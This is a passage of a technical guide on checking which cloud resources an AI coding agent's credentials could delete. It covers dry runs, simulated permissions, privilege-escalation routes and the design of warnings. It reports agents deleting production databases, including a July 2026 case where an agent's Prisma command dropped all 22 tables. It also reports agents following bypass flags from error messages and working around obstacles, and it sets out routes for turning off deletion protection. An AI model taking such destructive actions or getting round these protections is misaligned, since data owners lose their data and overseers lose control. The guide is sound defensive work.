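`DryRun` is optional, and without it the command above is an ordinary request to delete the volume. The flag could be lost if a script reads it from an empty variable, or if a wrapper program doesn't pass on options it doesn't recognize. A service that imitates the EC2 API might also accept the flag but ignore it. In each case, running the check would delete the volume.

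The agent should never write these commands itself. Fixed code in the tool should add the flag to every request and refuse any operation that isn't on a short list of those known to support the flag. Before relying on this code, the developer can run it against an empty volume in a separate test account and confirm that the volume still exists.

Options with similar names may not test permissions. The `--dryrun` option of `aws s3 rm`, AWS's command for deleting S3 files, prints the deletions that the command would attempt without checking whether the credential permits them. Its output can therefore include files that the credential can't delete.

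AWS's key management service, KMS, has a dry run that can show whether a credential can use a key, but not whether it can destroy one. AWS's *Testing your permissions* lists fifteen operations that support the dry-run flag, including `Encrypt`, `Decrypt` and `CreateGrant`. `ScheduleKeyDeletion` isn't one of them, and its request has fields only for the key and the waiting period.

AWS bills a KMS dry run like a normal request, counts it against the account's request quota and records it in the CloudTrail log. A tool that tests `Decrypt` on hundreds of keys in quick succession could use up the quota that a live application needs to read its own data.

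For key deletion, the tool has to go back to simulation and include the key's own policy. It can skip keys in other accounts, because AWS doesn't allow `ScheduleKeyDeletion` across accounts.

### Services with no dry run

S3 has no dry run for deleting a bucket or an object, so the tool has only the simulated results for `deploy-agent`. If a resource control policy stops the agent from deleting the bucket's objects, the tool can't discover this with a harmless live request. It should keep the warning and explain that it is based on a simulation.

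Trying to delete a dummy resource tests only whether the credential can delete that dummy. In PostgreSQL, whoever creates a table normally owns it, so a login can drop its own test table even if it can't drop anyone else's. On EC2, `deploy-agent` would fail to delete a dummy volume that had no tags, yet it could delete every volume marked `staging`. If the dummy did have that tag, the deletion would succeed whether or not `deploy-agent` could delete production volumes.

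The attempt also needs permission to create things, which a narrow credential may not have, and it can leave those things behind if the deletion fails. The greater danger is that the test sends a real deletion request, so a wrong name in a variable could direct it at real data.

Trying to delete an S3 object that doesn't exist puts no contents at risk, but it tests only one name in one bucket, and a policy may treat other names differently. If the bucket keeps old versions, the request also adds a delete marker.

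A tool could also copy TruffleHog's technique and send a malformed deletion request, but this works only if the service checks permissions before it checks the format. If it checks the format first, the error doesn't show whether the credential can delete anything. The tool would also rely on the service to reject the request, and a version of the API with looser validation might carry it out.

### The methods compared

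| Method | Coverage | Rights the credential needs | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| `testIamPermissions` | Named permissions on one resource, for most Google Cloud resources | No IAM role | Changes nothing |
| `kubectl auth can-i` | One action on one type or object, under any authorization system | A working login | Changes nothing, but can resemble reconnaissance |
| Kubernetes rules review | All actions in one namespace, sometimes with gaps | A working login | Changes nothing, but can resemble reconnaissance |
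| Azure permission listing | All permissions at one level, with wildcards to expand | `Microsoft.Authorization/permissions/read` | Changes nothing |
| PostgreSQL privilege functions | Privileges and ownership in one database | A login that can connect | Opens a database connection |
| EC2 dry run | One operation on one named resource, with its actual tags | Only the permission under test, but the tool needs the resource's ID | Deletes the resource if the flag goes missing |
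| KMS dry run | Fifteen operations, not including key deletion | Only the permission under test | Adds to the bill, the quota and the log |
| Real deletion of a dummy | The dummy only | Usually permission to create it as well | Can leave debris or delete real data by mistake |

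## Indirect routes to deletion

Dry runs, simulations and permission queries test what a credential can do directly. A credential that looks safe in all of them can still lead to a deletion, because some permissions let their holder gain other permissions. The simulation of `deploy-agent` returned `implicitDeny` for deleting a database, but the user's policy also lets it assume the role `db-admin`.

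Security auditors call it privilege escalation when a principal uses the permissions it has to gain others that nobody meant it to have. Auditors usually look for routes to full administrator access. A deletion check needs a wider search, because a role that only manages databases can still delete one. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025), which presents a public library of escalation routes on AWS, similarly says that reaching a second principal without administrator access matters if that principal can access sensitive data that the first cannot.

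### How a credential gains access

The simplest route is to take on another role. For example, `deploy-agent` can take on `db-admin` if the trust policy on `db-admin` allows it. The new role may in turn be able to take on others. In a scenario from *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025), a developer who should see only development storage can reach production resources through a chain of roles.

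Some credentials can be used to change their own permissions. A user might be able to attach a broader policy to itself, join a group with more access, or delete a policy that contains the only `Deny`. A user might also be able to change the permissions set on a resource. ramimac.me's *An AWS IAM Security Tooling Reference [2024]* (2024) cites a check for buckets where a user can't delete objects but can replace the bucket's policy, and so could let anyone delete the objects.

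Permissions that do little alone can be dangerous together. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), which introduces a free tool for mapping routes through AWS, gives the example of creating a role, attaching a policy to it and assuming it. An agent whose credential has all three permissions can gain administrator access, even if the account had no powerful role for it to assume.

A read-only credential can also lead to deletion if it can read other credentials. Cloud services store passwords and tokens for applications, and Datadog notes that even permission to list an account's Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on request) often exposes credentials in their settings. To find out what the exposed credentials can delete, the checking tool would have to read them, which creates another copy that could leak. It can instead report which credentials are readable and ask the user what they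 give access to.

### Automated systems with stronger rights

Companies often give their most powerful credentials to automated systems, such as deployment pipelines, which release software when someone changes the code, and infrastructure-as-code tools. An infrastructure-as-code tool, such as Terraform or AWS's CloudFormation, creates and deletes cloud resources to match a file. If someone removes a database from the file, the tool will normally delete the database on its next run, using its own permissions. An agent that can edit the file and start the run may therefore be able to delete the database without a new login or permission to delete databases.

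CloudFormation manages resources in groups called stacks, and a stack can have its own role. SpecterOps points out that anyone who can update such a stack effectively holds that role. Similarly, anyone who can replace a Lambda function's code can run their own code with the function's permissions.

A route of this kind depends on more than the first permission. According to Datadog Security Labs, an attacker who has permission to change a function's code also needs a function that exists, a role with useful permissions attached to it, and something to run it. If the credential can run the function, the attacker needs nothing else to run it. The tool should check these facts before it reports a route.

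### Protections the credential can remove

Many services let an owner block deletion with a setting. While deletion protection is on for an RDS database, even an administrator can't delete it. The setting isn't a policy, so a simulation can return `allowed` for a deletion that the live service would reject.

An agent can get around deletion protection if its credentials let it turn the protection off. On RDS, a credential with only `rds:DeleteDBInstance` can't delete a protected database, but one that also has `rds:ModifyDBInstance` can turn off the protection and then delete the database. The same `ModifyDBInstance` operation can also set a database's backup retention to zero.

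For each protection, the tool should therefore check which permission allows its removal and whether the agent can obtain that permission. A removable protection still helps against a single mistaken request, but the tool shouldn't treat the credential as safe because of it. An agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it, as the PocketOS agent did. S3's compliance mode is stronger because nobody, including the account's root user, can delete a locked object version before its retention period ends.

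Cloudsplaining, a tool that reports overly broad AWS policies, gives a partial list of permissions to look for. Its sample output includes `s3:PutBucketVersioning`, `s3:PutBucketObjectLockConfiguration` and `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` alongside `s3:DeleteBucket`. The output doesn't show which of these remove a protection, so whoever builds the credential check still has to link each one to the setting it affects.

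### Searching for a route

A tool can find indirect routes by treating permissions as a graph, in which principals and resources are points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). An edge runs from one node to another when a permission gives further access, such as from a user to a role the user can assume. The tool then checks whether any chain of edges leads from the agent's credentials to a destructive action.

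The search starts from every credential the agent can find and repeats until it discovers nothing new:

```
controlled = every principal whose credential the agent can find

repeat:
    for each unused edge:
        if the controlled principals can make every request it requires
           and its other requirements hold:
            add the principal or permissions it leads to
until a full pass adds nothing

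report every destructive action the controlled principals can perform
```

The search always ends, because each pass only adds to a finite set. It also keeps all the access gained earlier, because an agent that assumes a role doesn't lose its original key. It can therefore find cases where an agent could turn off a database's protection through one role and delete the database through another.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) use this kind of search in *TAC*. They reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and extracted 219 templates for ways that permissions can spread from one principal or service to another. On a real company's configuration with 251 entities and 27,939 connections, their tool finished within 40 seconds. That may be acceptable for a daily check but is slow for a check before every agent session, so a tool could save the graph and rebuild it when policies change.

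### From `deploy-agent` to a database

Suppose the company's production database is called `orders` and has deletion protection on. The role `db-admin` accepts `deploy-agent` in its trust policy, and its own policy allows both deleting and modifying the database. No other policy or condition blocks these actions. The route looks like this:

```
deploy-agent
    |  sts:AssumeRole, accepted by the role's trust policy
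    v
db-admin
    |  rds:ModifyDBInstance turns off deletion protection
    |  rds:DeleteDBInstance deletes the database
    v
orders
```

The tool first simulates `sts:AssumeRole` for `deploy-agent`, then reads the trust policy of `db-admin`. Both allow `deploy-agent` to assume the role, so the tool adds `db-admin` to the principals the agent controls. It then simulates the two database actions for `db-admin` and gets `allowed` for both. `deploy-agent` can therefore delete `orders` by assuming `db-admin`, although the direct check correctly found that it has no permission of its own to do so.

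A small change can block the route. If the trust policy requires multi-factor authentication, such as a code from the owner's phone, an agent with only the access key can't assume the role. If `db-admin` can't modify the database, the protection stays on unless the agent can turn it off some other way.

The simulation is a safer way to test the first step than assuming the role, though it may miss some conditions. Assuming the role would create a temporary login that can delete the database, possibly in an environment the agent can read.

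### What existing tools detect

Cloudsplaining looks for policies that allow actions on every resource instead of specific ones. In `deploy-agent`'s policy, it would probably flag the volume statement, whose resource is `*`, but not the `db-admin` statement, which names one role. Cloudsplaining's *Triage Guidance* says the tool doesn't evaluate conditions, so it would also ignore the `staging` tag. The guidance advises users to check for themselves who can assume powerful roles.

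PMapper (Principal Mapper) would do better here. According to NCC Group's *Principal Mapper*, the tool models users and roles as a graph, and when someone asks who can perform an action, it also checks the other principals each user can reach. A query for `rds:DeleteDBInstance` should list `deploy-agent` because it can reach `db-admin`. PMapper's built-in search for privilege escalation might miss `deploy-agent`, because it looks for routes to administrator access and `db-admin` isn't an administrator.

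| | Cloudsplaining | PMapper | AWSHound |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | One policy at a time | Users, roles and the routes between them | Principals and resources across an organization |
| Chains of roles | Doesn't follow them | Follows them | Follows them |
| Conditions | Ignores them | Tests values the user supplies in a query | Records them, and assumes unknown ones allow access |
| Organization policies | Ignores them | Includes SCPs | Includes SCPs and RCPs |
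| `deploy-agent` and the database | Misses the route | Should find it if asked about the deletion | Should find the role, but doesn't collect RDS databases |

The PMapper column mostly follows Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable*, which compared four tools in September 2021. None of the four handled conditions automatically. Some conditions depend on facts that aren't in the policies for any tool to read, such as the address a future request will come from.

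Open-source tools have fallen behind in detecting these routes as AWS adds services. Datadog's library contains 65 routes, including 27 that none of the open-source tools it evaluated detected. haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026) found that Cloudsplaining detected 20 of 57 routes and PMapper detected 19. The author maintains a competing tool, and 25 of the routes came from that tool's catalogue. Of the other 32, Cloudsplaining detected 20 and PMapper detected 14. PMapper's last release was in January 2022, and it doesn't run on Python 3.10 or later without changes.

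These scores are rough. Bishop Fox found that PMapper detects a user who can create an access key for someone else, but the later test counted this case as a miss. The later test matched tool output by searching for names, which its author admits was noisy. Both tests also count routes to greater access in general, so they don't measure how many routes to deletion a tool would find.

Hu and colleagues report that PMapper missed 12% of the routes in their synthetic test set and Cloudsplaining missed 26%. Both missed the routes in two real company configurations, while the researchers' own tool missed none in any set. They say PMapper missed routes because it can't follow those that run code as another principal, but this is doubtful, since Bishop Fox's table lists several such routes that it detects. They also treat every tool as free of false alarms, although Cloudsplaining's documentation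 warns of them. Every configuration in their test contained a real route, so the test couldn't measure how often a tool reports a route that doesn't exist.

All three tools can miss routes through accounts they can't read. AWSHound skips an account if it can't log in there, and it normally needs access to the organization's management account to read the organization's policies. It records which Kubernetes clusters exist but never connects to them. None of them represents what happens inside GitHub, so a route from a GitHub token through a deployment pipeline to AWS would start outside their graphs. The checking tool has to add the missing edge by finding out which repositories can trigger which pipelines and what role each pipeline uses.

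### Why following every edge gives false alarms

When SpecterOps ran AWSHound on an organization with more than 500 accounts, the resulting graph had about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges. If each principal led to three others, a credential would have three one-step routes and 243 five-step routes.

Longer routes are also less likely to work. If a tool includes doubtful edges, each with a 90% chance of being real, a route of five such edges has a 59% chance of being real (0.9⁵), assuming the errors are independent. A tool that reports every route will therefore list so many long, doubtful routes that the short, reliable ones are hard to find.

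The best first step is to remove edges that the policies rule out, because this reduces false alarms without hiding any real route. In one of SpecterOps' examples, a deployment role has a policy that lets it create a function and pass it an administrator's role, but the deployment role's permissions boundary omits the permission to pass roles, so the route doesn't exist. A tool that read only the first policy would still report the route. Security Risk Advisors' *Pruning Garden Paths in AWS with Neph* describes a similar fault in older tools, which looked for a permission in a principal's policies without considering explicit denies.

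Other ways of shortening the report can hide real routes. AWSHound records 156 kinds of edge but follows only 36 when it searches for routes. It doesn't follow the edge for reading a stored secret, because the secret may not contain a login. That is reasonable for an attack map, but a deletion check that did the same would miss an agent that could read a database password and use it to drop every table.

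Limiting the number of steps has a similar drawback. A limit of one would still find `db-admin`, and a limit of three or four would remove many doubtful routes. But a limit of three or four would also have missed routes in both of the real configurations that Hu and colleagues tested, which contained routes of five or more steps. Listing the shortest routes first keeps the long ones available.

The user can also list the resources that need protecting, such as production databases and their backups, and have the tool report only routes that end at them. The tool can then search backwards from those resources and skip most of the graph. This works only if the list is complete. It might omit, for example, a volume still tagged `staging` after its server moved to production.

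Exclusions need the most care. Cloudsplaining skips the `AdministratorAccess` policy by default to save time, and its guidance says that findings about roles that build infrastructure will "usually be false positives", because those roles need broad permissions. Even if approved, such a role can delete a database, and so can an agent that reaches it. A deletion check should keep these roles in the graph and let the user mark them as expected. If it limits the search, it should state the limit in the result, because "no route of up to four steps to the marked databases" is a much weaker finding than "no route".

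## Reaching a verdict from incomplete answers

By this point the tool may have a simulation, a dry run, a permission query and a route search for the same credential, and their answers can conflict or have gaps. It has to turn them into something the user can act on. A workable scheme gives each combination of credential, action and resource one of four verdicts:

- Allowed: the credential can perform the action on the resource directly.
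- Reachable indirectly: the credential can't perform the action itself, but it can gain access that does, and the tool has confirmed every step.
- Denied: the credential can't perform the action, either directly or by any route the tool searched.
- Unknown: the tool couldn't establish any of the above.

One reliable yes is enough for "allowed". "Denied" takes much more, because the tool needs a no from a method that covers every policy that could grant access, and a completed search for routes. For `deploy-agent`, the verdicts might look like this:

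| Question | What the tool learned | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Delete objects in `acme-uploads` | The simulation returned `allowed` | Allowed |
| Delete the bucket itself | The SCP denies it, and no route gets around the SCP | Denied |
| Delete a volume whose tags the tool can't read | The simulation returned `implicitDeny` and listed a missing tag | Unknown |
| Delete objects in `acme-archive` | The simulation returned `implicitDeny`, but the tool couldn't fetch the bucket's policy | Unknown |
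| Delete the `orders` database | The simulation returned `implicitDeny`, but every step through `db-admin` works | Reachable indirectly |

If two methods disagree, the tool should prefer the one that accounts for more of the rules. A dry run that returns `UnauthorizedOperation` therefore outweighs a simulation that returns `allowed` for the same volume.

### Whether "unknown" should pass

agentcheck lets unknowns pass. Pringled reasons that they represent incomplete checks, not confirmed risks. That is sensible on an unreliable network, since a team whose builds fail whenever AWS responds slowly will soon remove the check. *kiff-scan*, a scanner that reads the code of an agent's tools, has the opposite policy for its assessment reports. It marks missing evidence as "not evidenced" or "not assessable" and never counts it as a pass.

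Passing every unknown is risky because narrow AWS keys are especially likely to come back as unknown, even if all they can do is delete databases. But blocking every unknown would block GitHub's fine-grained tokens, for instance, and push developers back to classic tokens, which are usually broader.

How the tool should handle a missing answer depends on why it is missing. After a timeout, the tool can try again. If it lacks a tag or a policy, it can use a second identity to look it up or ask the user. If the provider offers no way to find out, the tool can report the most the credential could do, such as delete everything its owner can delete.

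Some unknowns will remain. In an interactive session, the user can decide what to do about them. A pipeline has no user to make that decision, so it should probably block when the worst case is the permanent loss of production data, and otherwise record the unknown and continue.

### Weighing a warning against the loss

Warning about everything has a cost as well. A simple rule is to warn when the probability of a wrongful deletion, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost of the interruption:

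```
warn if  q × w × L > C

q = probability that the credential can perform the deletion
w = probability that the agent wrongly performs it this session, if it can
L = loss if that happens
C = cost of interrupting the user
```

The figures in this example are invented. Losing the production database would cost $200,000, and losing a staging volume would cost $500. An agent that can delete a resource does so wrongly in one session in 10,000. Reading a warning takes a developer two minutes, which costs $3.

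| Verdict and resource | q | Expected loss per session | Warn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed, production database | 1 | $20 | Yes |
| Unknown, production database | 0.3 | $6 | Yes |
| Denied, production database | 0.01 | $0.20 | No |
| Allowed, staging volume | 1 | $0.05 | No |

On these figures, not knowing whether the credential can delete the production database justifies a warning whenever the chance that it can is above 15%. The same rule applies to blocking, which costs more. If stopping the session costs $50, the $20 expected loss justifies a warning but not a block. A database migration might make a wrongful deletion ten times as likely, which would raise the expected loss to $200 and justify the block.

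The rule assumes that a warning always prevents the loss. If users act on only one warning in five, the benefit of the warning about the unknown falls from $6 to $1.20, which no longer justifies the interruption.

The hardest number to estimate is *w*. You can't estimate it from incident reports alone, because they leave out the sessions where nothing went wrong. The rule is more reliable for ranking resources, since *w* cancels out when two resources are equally likely to suffer a mistake. But it measures loss only in money, so it understates the danger to a small company that couldn't survive losing its database.

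### Changes after the check

A verdict describes the credential at the moment of the check. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a policy change typically takes two minutes to spread through the system but can take seven minutes or more. A group membership change typically takes several minutes and can take hours. Removing someone from a group generally takes longer to spread than adding them, so they tend to keep the old access for a while after the removal.

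On AWS, a check run just after a permission change can wrongly indicate that a credential is safe. AWS's *How to monitor and query IAM resources at scale* explains that the system that stores policies shows a change immediately, while the system that authorizes requests may lag by several seconds or longer. If a user removes a credential's permission to delete databases and repeats the check at once, a tool that reads the stored policy will report "denied" while the old permission still works. The simulator probably has the same weakness because it belongs to the IAM API, but a dry run shouldn't, since it goes through the authorization system.

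Other changes happen during the session. The user might log in to another cloud account, a colleague might create a database, or the agent might find a new token. The tool should timestamp each verdict and search for credentials again when a credential file changes. On AWS, it can also use the CloudTrail log and the event service EventBridge to detect policy changes, then recheck only the credentials those changes affect. These steps shorten the time between checking a credential and using it, but what the credential can delete may still change in between.

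### How the number of questions grows

Frequent rechecking takes many questions because a full check covers every combination of credential, action and resource. If an agent can reach five credentials, the catalogue lists 20 destructive actions and the company has 400 resources (again, invented figures), each full check takes 40,000 questions.

Most of those questions pair an action with a resource it doesn't apply to, such as `DeleteVolume` with a bucket. If four actions apply to each resource, 8,000 questions remain. If the tool checks only the 12 resources the user has marked as production, 240 remain, but the tool will miss anything the user forgot to mark.

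The number of requests depends on the method. The AWS simulator accepts lists of actions and resources and can return up to 1,000 results per page, while an EC2 dry run tests one operation on one volume. AWS warns that a program that reads every principal, policy and policy version separately could send tens of thousands of requests and be throttled, meaning the service refuses calls because it has received too many. A throttled check returns no answer, so a heavy scan can increase the number of unknown results.

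AWS recommends bulk calls instead, such as `GetAccountAuthorizationDetails`, which returns an account's users and roles along with their policies. For some of this data, AWS suggests refreshing no more than once every 24 hours, which would leave the tool working from policies up to a day old. A reasonable compromise is to search the saved data for routes and send live probes for the few production resources before each session.

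### Rights, logs and where to run the check

The bulk call also returns each role's trust policy. An agent that could read the output would see which roles it might be able to assume, so the tool should keep its data where the agent can't open it. AWS suggests `SimulateCustomPolicy` for administrators who don't want to disclose other users' permissions. It tests only the policies that the caller supplies as text, so someone still has to supply the right ones.

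Probing can also set off security alarms. Google Cloud reports a "Service Account Self-Investigation" finding when someone uses a service account's credential to investigate that account's own roles and permissions. Google treats this as a sign that the credential may be compromised and calls for immediate action.

Elastic's *Kubernetes Suspicious Self-Subject Review* (2022) describes a similar medium-severity alert for service accounts and cluster nodes that query Kubernetes for their own permissions. Elastic added a version for Google's hosted Kubernetes service in *GKE Suspicious Self-Subject Review via Service Account* (2026). A developer who runs `kubectl auth can-i` with a personal login shouldn't trigger these rules, but a tool that tests a service account's token from an old `.env` file probably would.

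The tool's operator should warn the security team before the first scan. The team can add an exception for the tool but should keep it narrow, for example by limiting it to one machine at known times. If the exception covered every self-review, an intruder with a stolen token could make the same requests unnoticed.

The agent shouldn't run the check itself, because an agent with a shell could edit the tool's settings or use the tool's credentials. But the search for credentials has to see the same files as the agent. A launcher can satisfy both requirements by running the search inside the agent's container, saving the result outside the container, and only then starting the agent.

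The agent should also have no way to override the check. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes database tools whose error messages include the flag that bypasses a warning, such as `--force` or `--accept-data-loss`. Agents often follow these messages. A credential check that printed its own bypass flag could lead agents to use it.

### A permitted command on the wrong database

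Even a correct verdict may not prevent a mistake, because permissions don't show what someone intends to do or which database holds the real data. A July 2026 case illustrates both limits.

The first-hand account is the developer's Reddit post. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) quotes the opening, where the developer says that Anthropic's Claude Code wiped their entire database within ten minutes. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5, was repairing the structure of a database on the hosting service Supabase, and the developer had given it access to production.

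The agent used Prisma, a toolkit that manages a database's structure through migrations, which are files of commands that change its tables. The command `prisma migrate diff` needs a shadow database, a disposable copy in which to replay the migration files, before it can compare them with another version of the structure. Prisma clears the shadow database first, and Madden, who writes for Prisma's own blog, confirms that it does so without a prompt. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's address, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

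Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells the post in more detail. The site lost its users, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma then rebuilt the tables from an outdated set of migrations, so two tables missing from those files were not recreated. The site was a personal project, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of its content. Antipov describes the error as mistaking production for a temporary environment. The command fits that description, but the agent could also have run it knowing that the address was production and not knowing that Prisma clears a shadow database.

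A credential check would have correctly returned "allowed" for the production login. It would have returned the same result for a login to a real shadow database, because a migration tool must be able to create and drop tables. According to Prisma's *About the shadow database*, a PostgreSQL login must be a superuser or have permission to create databases if Prisma is to set up the shadow database itself. The two logins differ in what their databases contain, which a permission query doesn't show.

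The tool could add this information by asking the user for a list of production addresses and checking each login against it. Its warning could then read "this login can drop all 22 tables in production". That warning might have helped less here than at PocketOS, because this developer had given the agent production access on purpose, whereas Crane hadn't known what his token could do.

People make the same mistake without an agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, which doesn't mention an agent, azarapersi reports running the same Prisma command against a company's live database on Railway and losing every table. Railway said in an automated reply that it couldn't restore the data, which is one more reason not to count on a provider's staff when grading a loss.

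Madden concludes that such cases are failures of the tools, and promotes a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database. His criticism is fair when a command erases a database without asking. He also concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds the production credentials from opening its own connection and running any command.

### What the agent's tools can call

Some agents have no shell and can act only through the tools their developer provides. The credential and the tools together determine what such an agent can delete. If a server holds a login that can drop the `orders` database but offers only a tool for reading orders, the agent can't drop the database through that server. The tool's limits no longer protect the database if the agent also has a shell and can read the server's login.

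For an agent without a shell, the check therefore has to cover what the code in the agent's tools can do. *kiff-scan* analyzes Python code for this without running it. It finds functions that a model can call, then checks whether a value the model chose reaches a destructive call with no approval or authorization step on the way. In its sample code, a tool called `drop_database` passes two such values to the call that deletes an RDS database, one of which controls whether the final snapshot is skipped.

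It also scanned a real MCP server for managing AWS permissions and found six tools that change permissions or credentials with no such step. They include `attach_user_policy` and `create_access_key`, which could open the indirect routes described earlier if the server's own credential is powerful enough. The `delete_user` tool takes an input named `confirmed`, which the model fills in, so if the input works as its name suggests, the model can confirm the user's deletion itself.

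The scanner marks most of its categories as state-dependent, meaning that an authorization check is necessary but not enough. Its example is a `DROP` command that is harmless on a drained replica but disastrous on the live database, although the caller has permission for both. It recommends checking the live state just before the action. Its maker also builds a product that does this, but the July case supports the recommendation. The scanner would probably not have prevented that case, because the agent was running commands directly.

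A finding from the code doesn't prove that the agent can delete anything, since the tool's credential may lack the permission. A clean result is also weak evidence that the agent can't. kiff-scan recognizes authorization steps by name, so it will clear a dangerous tool that calls a function named `authorize()`, even if that function always returns true. It also misses a destructive call if the tool reaches it through code in another module.

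### Measured accuracy

The developer of kiff-scan tested it on ten public repositories, with the expected findings labelled by hand. The scanner reported 11 of the 17 labelled findings (65%) and no false positives. It missed the other six because the destructive call was in another module. One of the six was `call_aws`, a tool in a server that gives agents access to AWS's API, and possibly the broadest tool in the test.

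Eleven correct findings aren't many, as *kiff-scan* acknowledges. If a quarter of its findings were generally wrong, it would get 11 right in a row about 4% of the time.

These figures are for a scanner of tool code. Other studies have measured parts of a credential check. Barnett and colleagues compared their model of AWS authorization with the live code, and Hu and colleagues measured how many escalation routes different tools miss. Neither test included finding the credentials on a developer's machine.

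A builder can test the whole check in a disposable cloud account. They would hide credentials in ordinary places, run the tool, then actually attempt each deletion and compare the results with the tool's verdicts. The cases should include tag conditions, bucket policies and chains of roles, since easy cases would make the tool look more accurate than it is. The builder should count false all-clears separately from false alarms because their consequences for the user are so different. To be 95% confident that fewer than one "denied" verdict in a hundred is wrong, the builder would need to test about 300 of them and find no errors.

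## Warning the user without being ignored

An accurate verdict prevents a loss only if it changes what the user does. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) uses a five-step model in which people must notice a warning, understand it, believe it, care about it and act on it. If any step fails, the later ones don't matter. Researchers have measured several of these steps on phones and in web browsers, and Anthropic has recently published figures for its coding agent.

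### Noticing and understanding

Felt and colleagues studied the screen that Android showed at the time before installing an app, which listed what the app would be able to use. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 users online. They also interviewed 25 others and watched them install a coupon app, without telling them that the study was about security.

About 17% of each group looked at the permissions. In the observed group, another 42% didn't know the screen listed any. Three people said they used to read the list but had stopped.

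Understanding was worse. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three of their multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. Broad headings caused some of the confusion. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and 32% thought it let an app charge their credit card, while 35% knew that it let the app make calls.

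People also struggled to work out what an app couldn't do. When asked whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge, 9 of 25 participants answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. To be sure that an app lacks a permission, a user has to know that the permission exists.

The researchers recommended describing risks instead of resources, so "full Internet access" might become "use your data plan". They also recommended dropping warnings without a clear risk, because people who see them learn that warnings don't matter.

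### Why some browser warnings work

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, give a more encouraging picture. They used data that Chrome and Firefox collect from consenting users to follow more than 25 million warnings, and counted how often people clicked through to the site anyway:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
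| The site's security certificate is invalid | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded the malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always right. They ignored certificate warnings more often, and those are often false alarms caused by a badly configured server. This is a good reason for a credential check to avoid false alarms, although accuracy can't explain why people ignored Chrome's certificate warning so much more often than Firefox's.

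Users' responses also depended on where the browser put the details. Chrome stated the specific certificate problem in the main text of the warning, and the rate at which users clicked through ranged from 57% for an expired certificate to 82% for an unknown issuer. Firefox named the problem only in a later dialog, where users confirmed at about the same rate whatever the problem was. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings. A credential check should therefore name the threatened database in the warning itself, because few users will open a report to find it.

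Requiring more clicks to dismiss a warning didn't seem to help. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users dismissed theirs more often. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people decide once and then click whatever is necessary, but they didn't design the study to test this.

### What repetition does

People respond less to a warning the more often they see it, even if it is well written. Psychologists call this habituation. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured it with brain scans in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* and found a dramatic drop in visual processing after the second exposure.

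In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues found that people's attention to warnings declined over a five-day working week, despite recovering partly between days. They then ran a three-week field experiment with people installing apps on their own devices, and adherence to the permission warnings fell substantially.

Users' adherence to a warning fell more slowly when its appearance kept changing, for instance with a symbol, a red background or a small movement. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports a 20 percent benefit. A tool that prints text in a terminal can vary its colours and layout, but it's unclear whether that would be enough.

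Habituation also spreads from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which ordinary notifications made people less responsive to security warnings, possibly even when they could consciously tell the two apart. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different from the notifications or required a different way of responding. Users would probably approve a credential warning by reflex if it looked like one more yes-or-no prompt from the agent.

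### How often users approve an agent's requests

Coding agents produce many approval prompts. Claude Code asked for approval before every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts. The newest figure, from August 2026, is 97%, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The two figures may cover different users, so the difference isn't necessarily a trend.

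A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a user who read every prompt and refused only the dangerous commands would still approve 99.9% of all commands. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests they consider some requests, though people may reject a plan because they want a different one.

Anthropic also ran a controlled test, which is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

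Anthropic tested the same commands in auto mode, where a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) takes over approvals. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands. Based on the published counts, about 110 of the 1,053 commands got past both the tester and the classifier.

The test may underestimate how much people catch. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose, and Anthropic had a product to promote. Akhawe and Felt describe the same problem in older browser research. In one laboratory study, 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Developers guarding their own production database might catch more than 13.6%. The drop during a session is harder to dismiss, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest.

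Some evidence comes from real work sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Anthropic used a model to grade them. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious, production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions aren't a random sample, and people may choose auto mode for different kinds of work.

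### What carries over to developers

Habituation probably carries over, because it appears in brain scans as well as in behaviour, and the testers' results fit it. Technical skill is unlikely to protect anyone. Akhawe and Felt treat Linux use as a rough sign of technical skill, and in Firefox, Linux users clicked through 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users. However, Linux users dismissed Chrome's malware warning less often than Windows users did.

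A developer who heeds a credential warning may have to rearrange their work before the agent can start, whereas someone who leaves a suspicious website can usually find another. But the developer can often do something more useful than cancel, such as moving a key out of the agent's reach.

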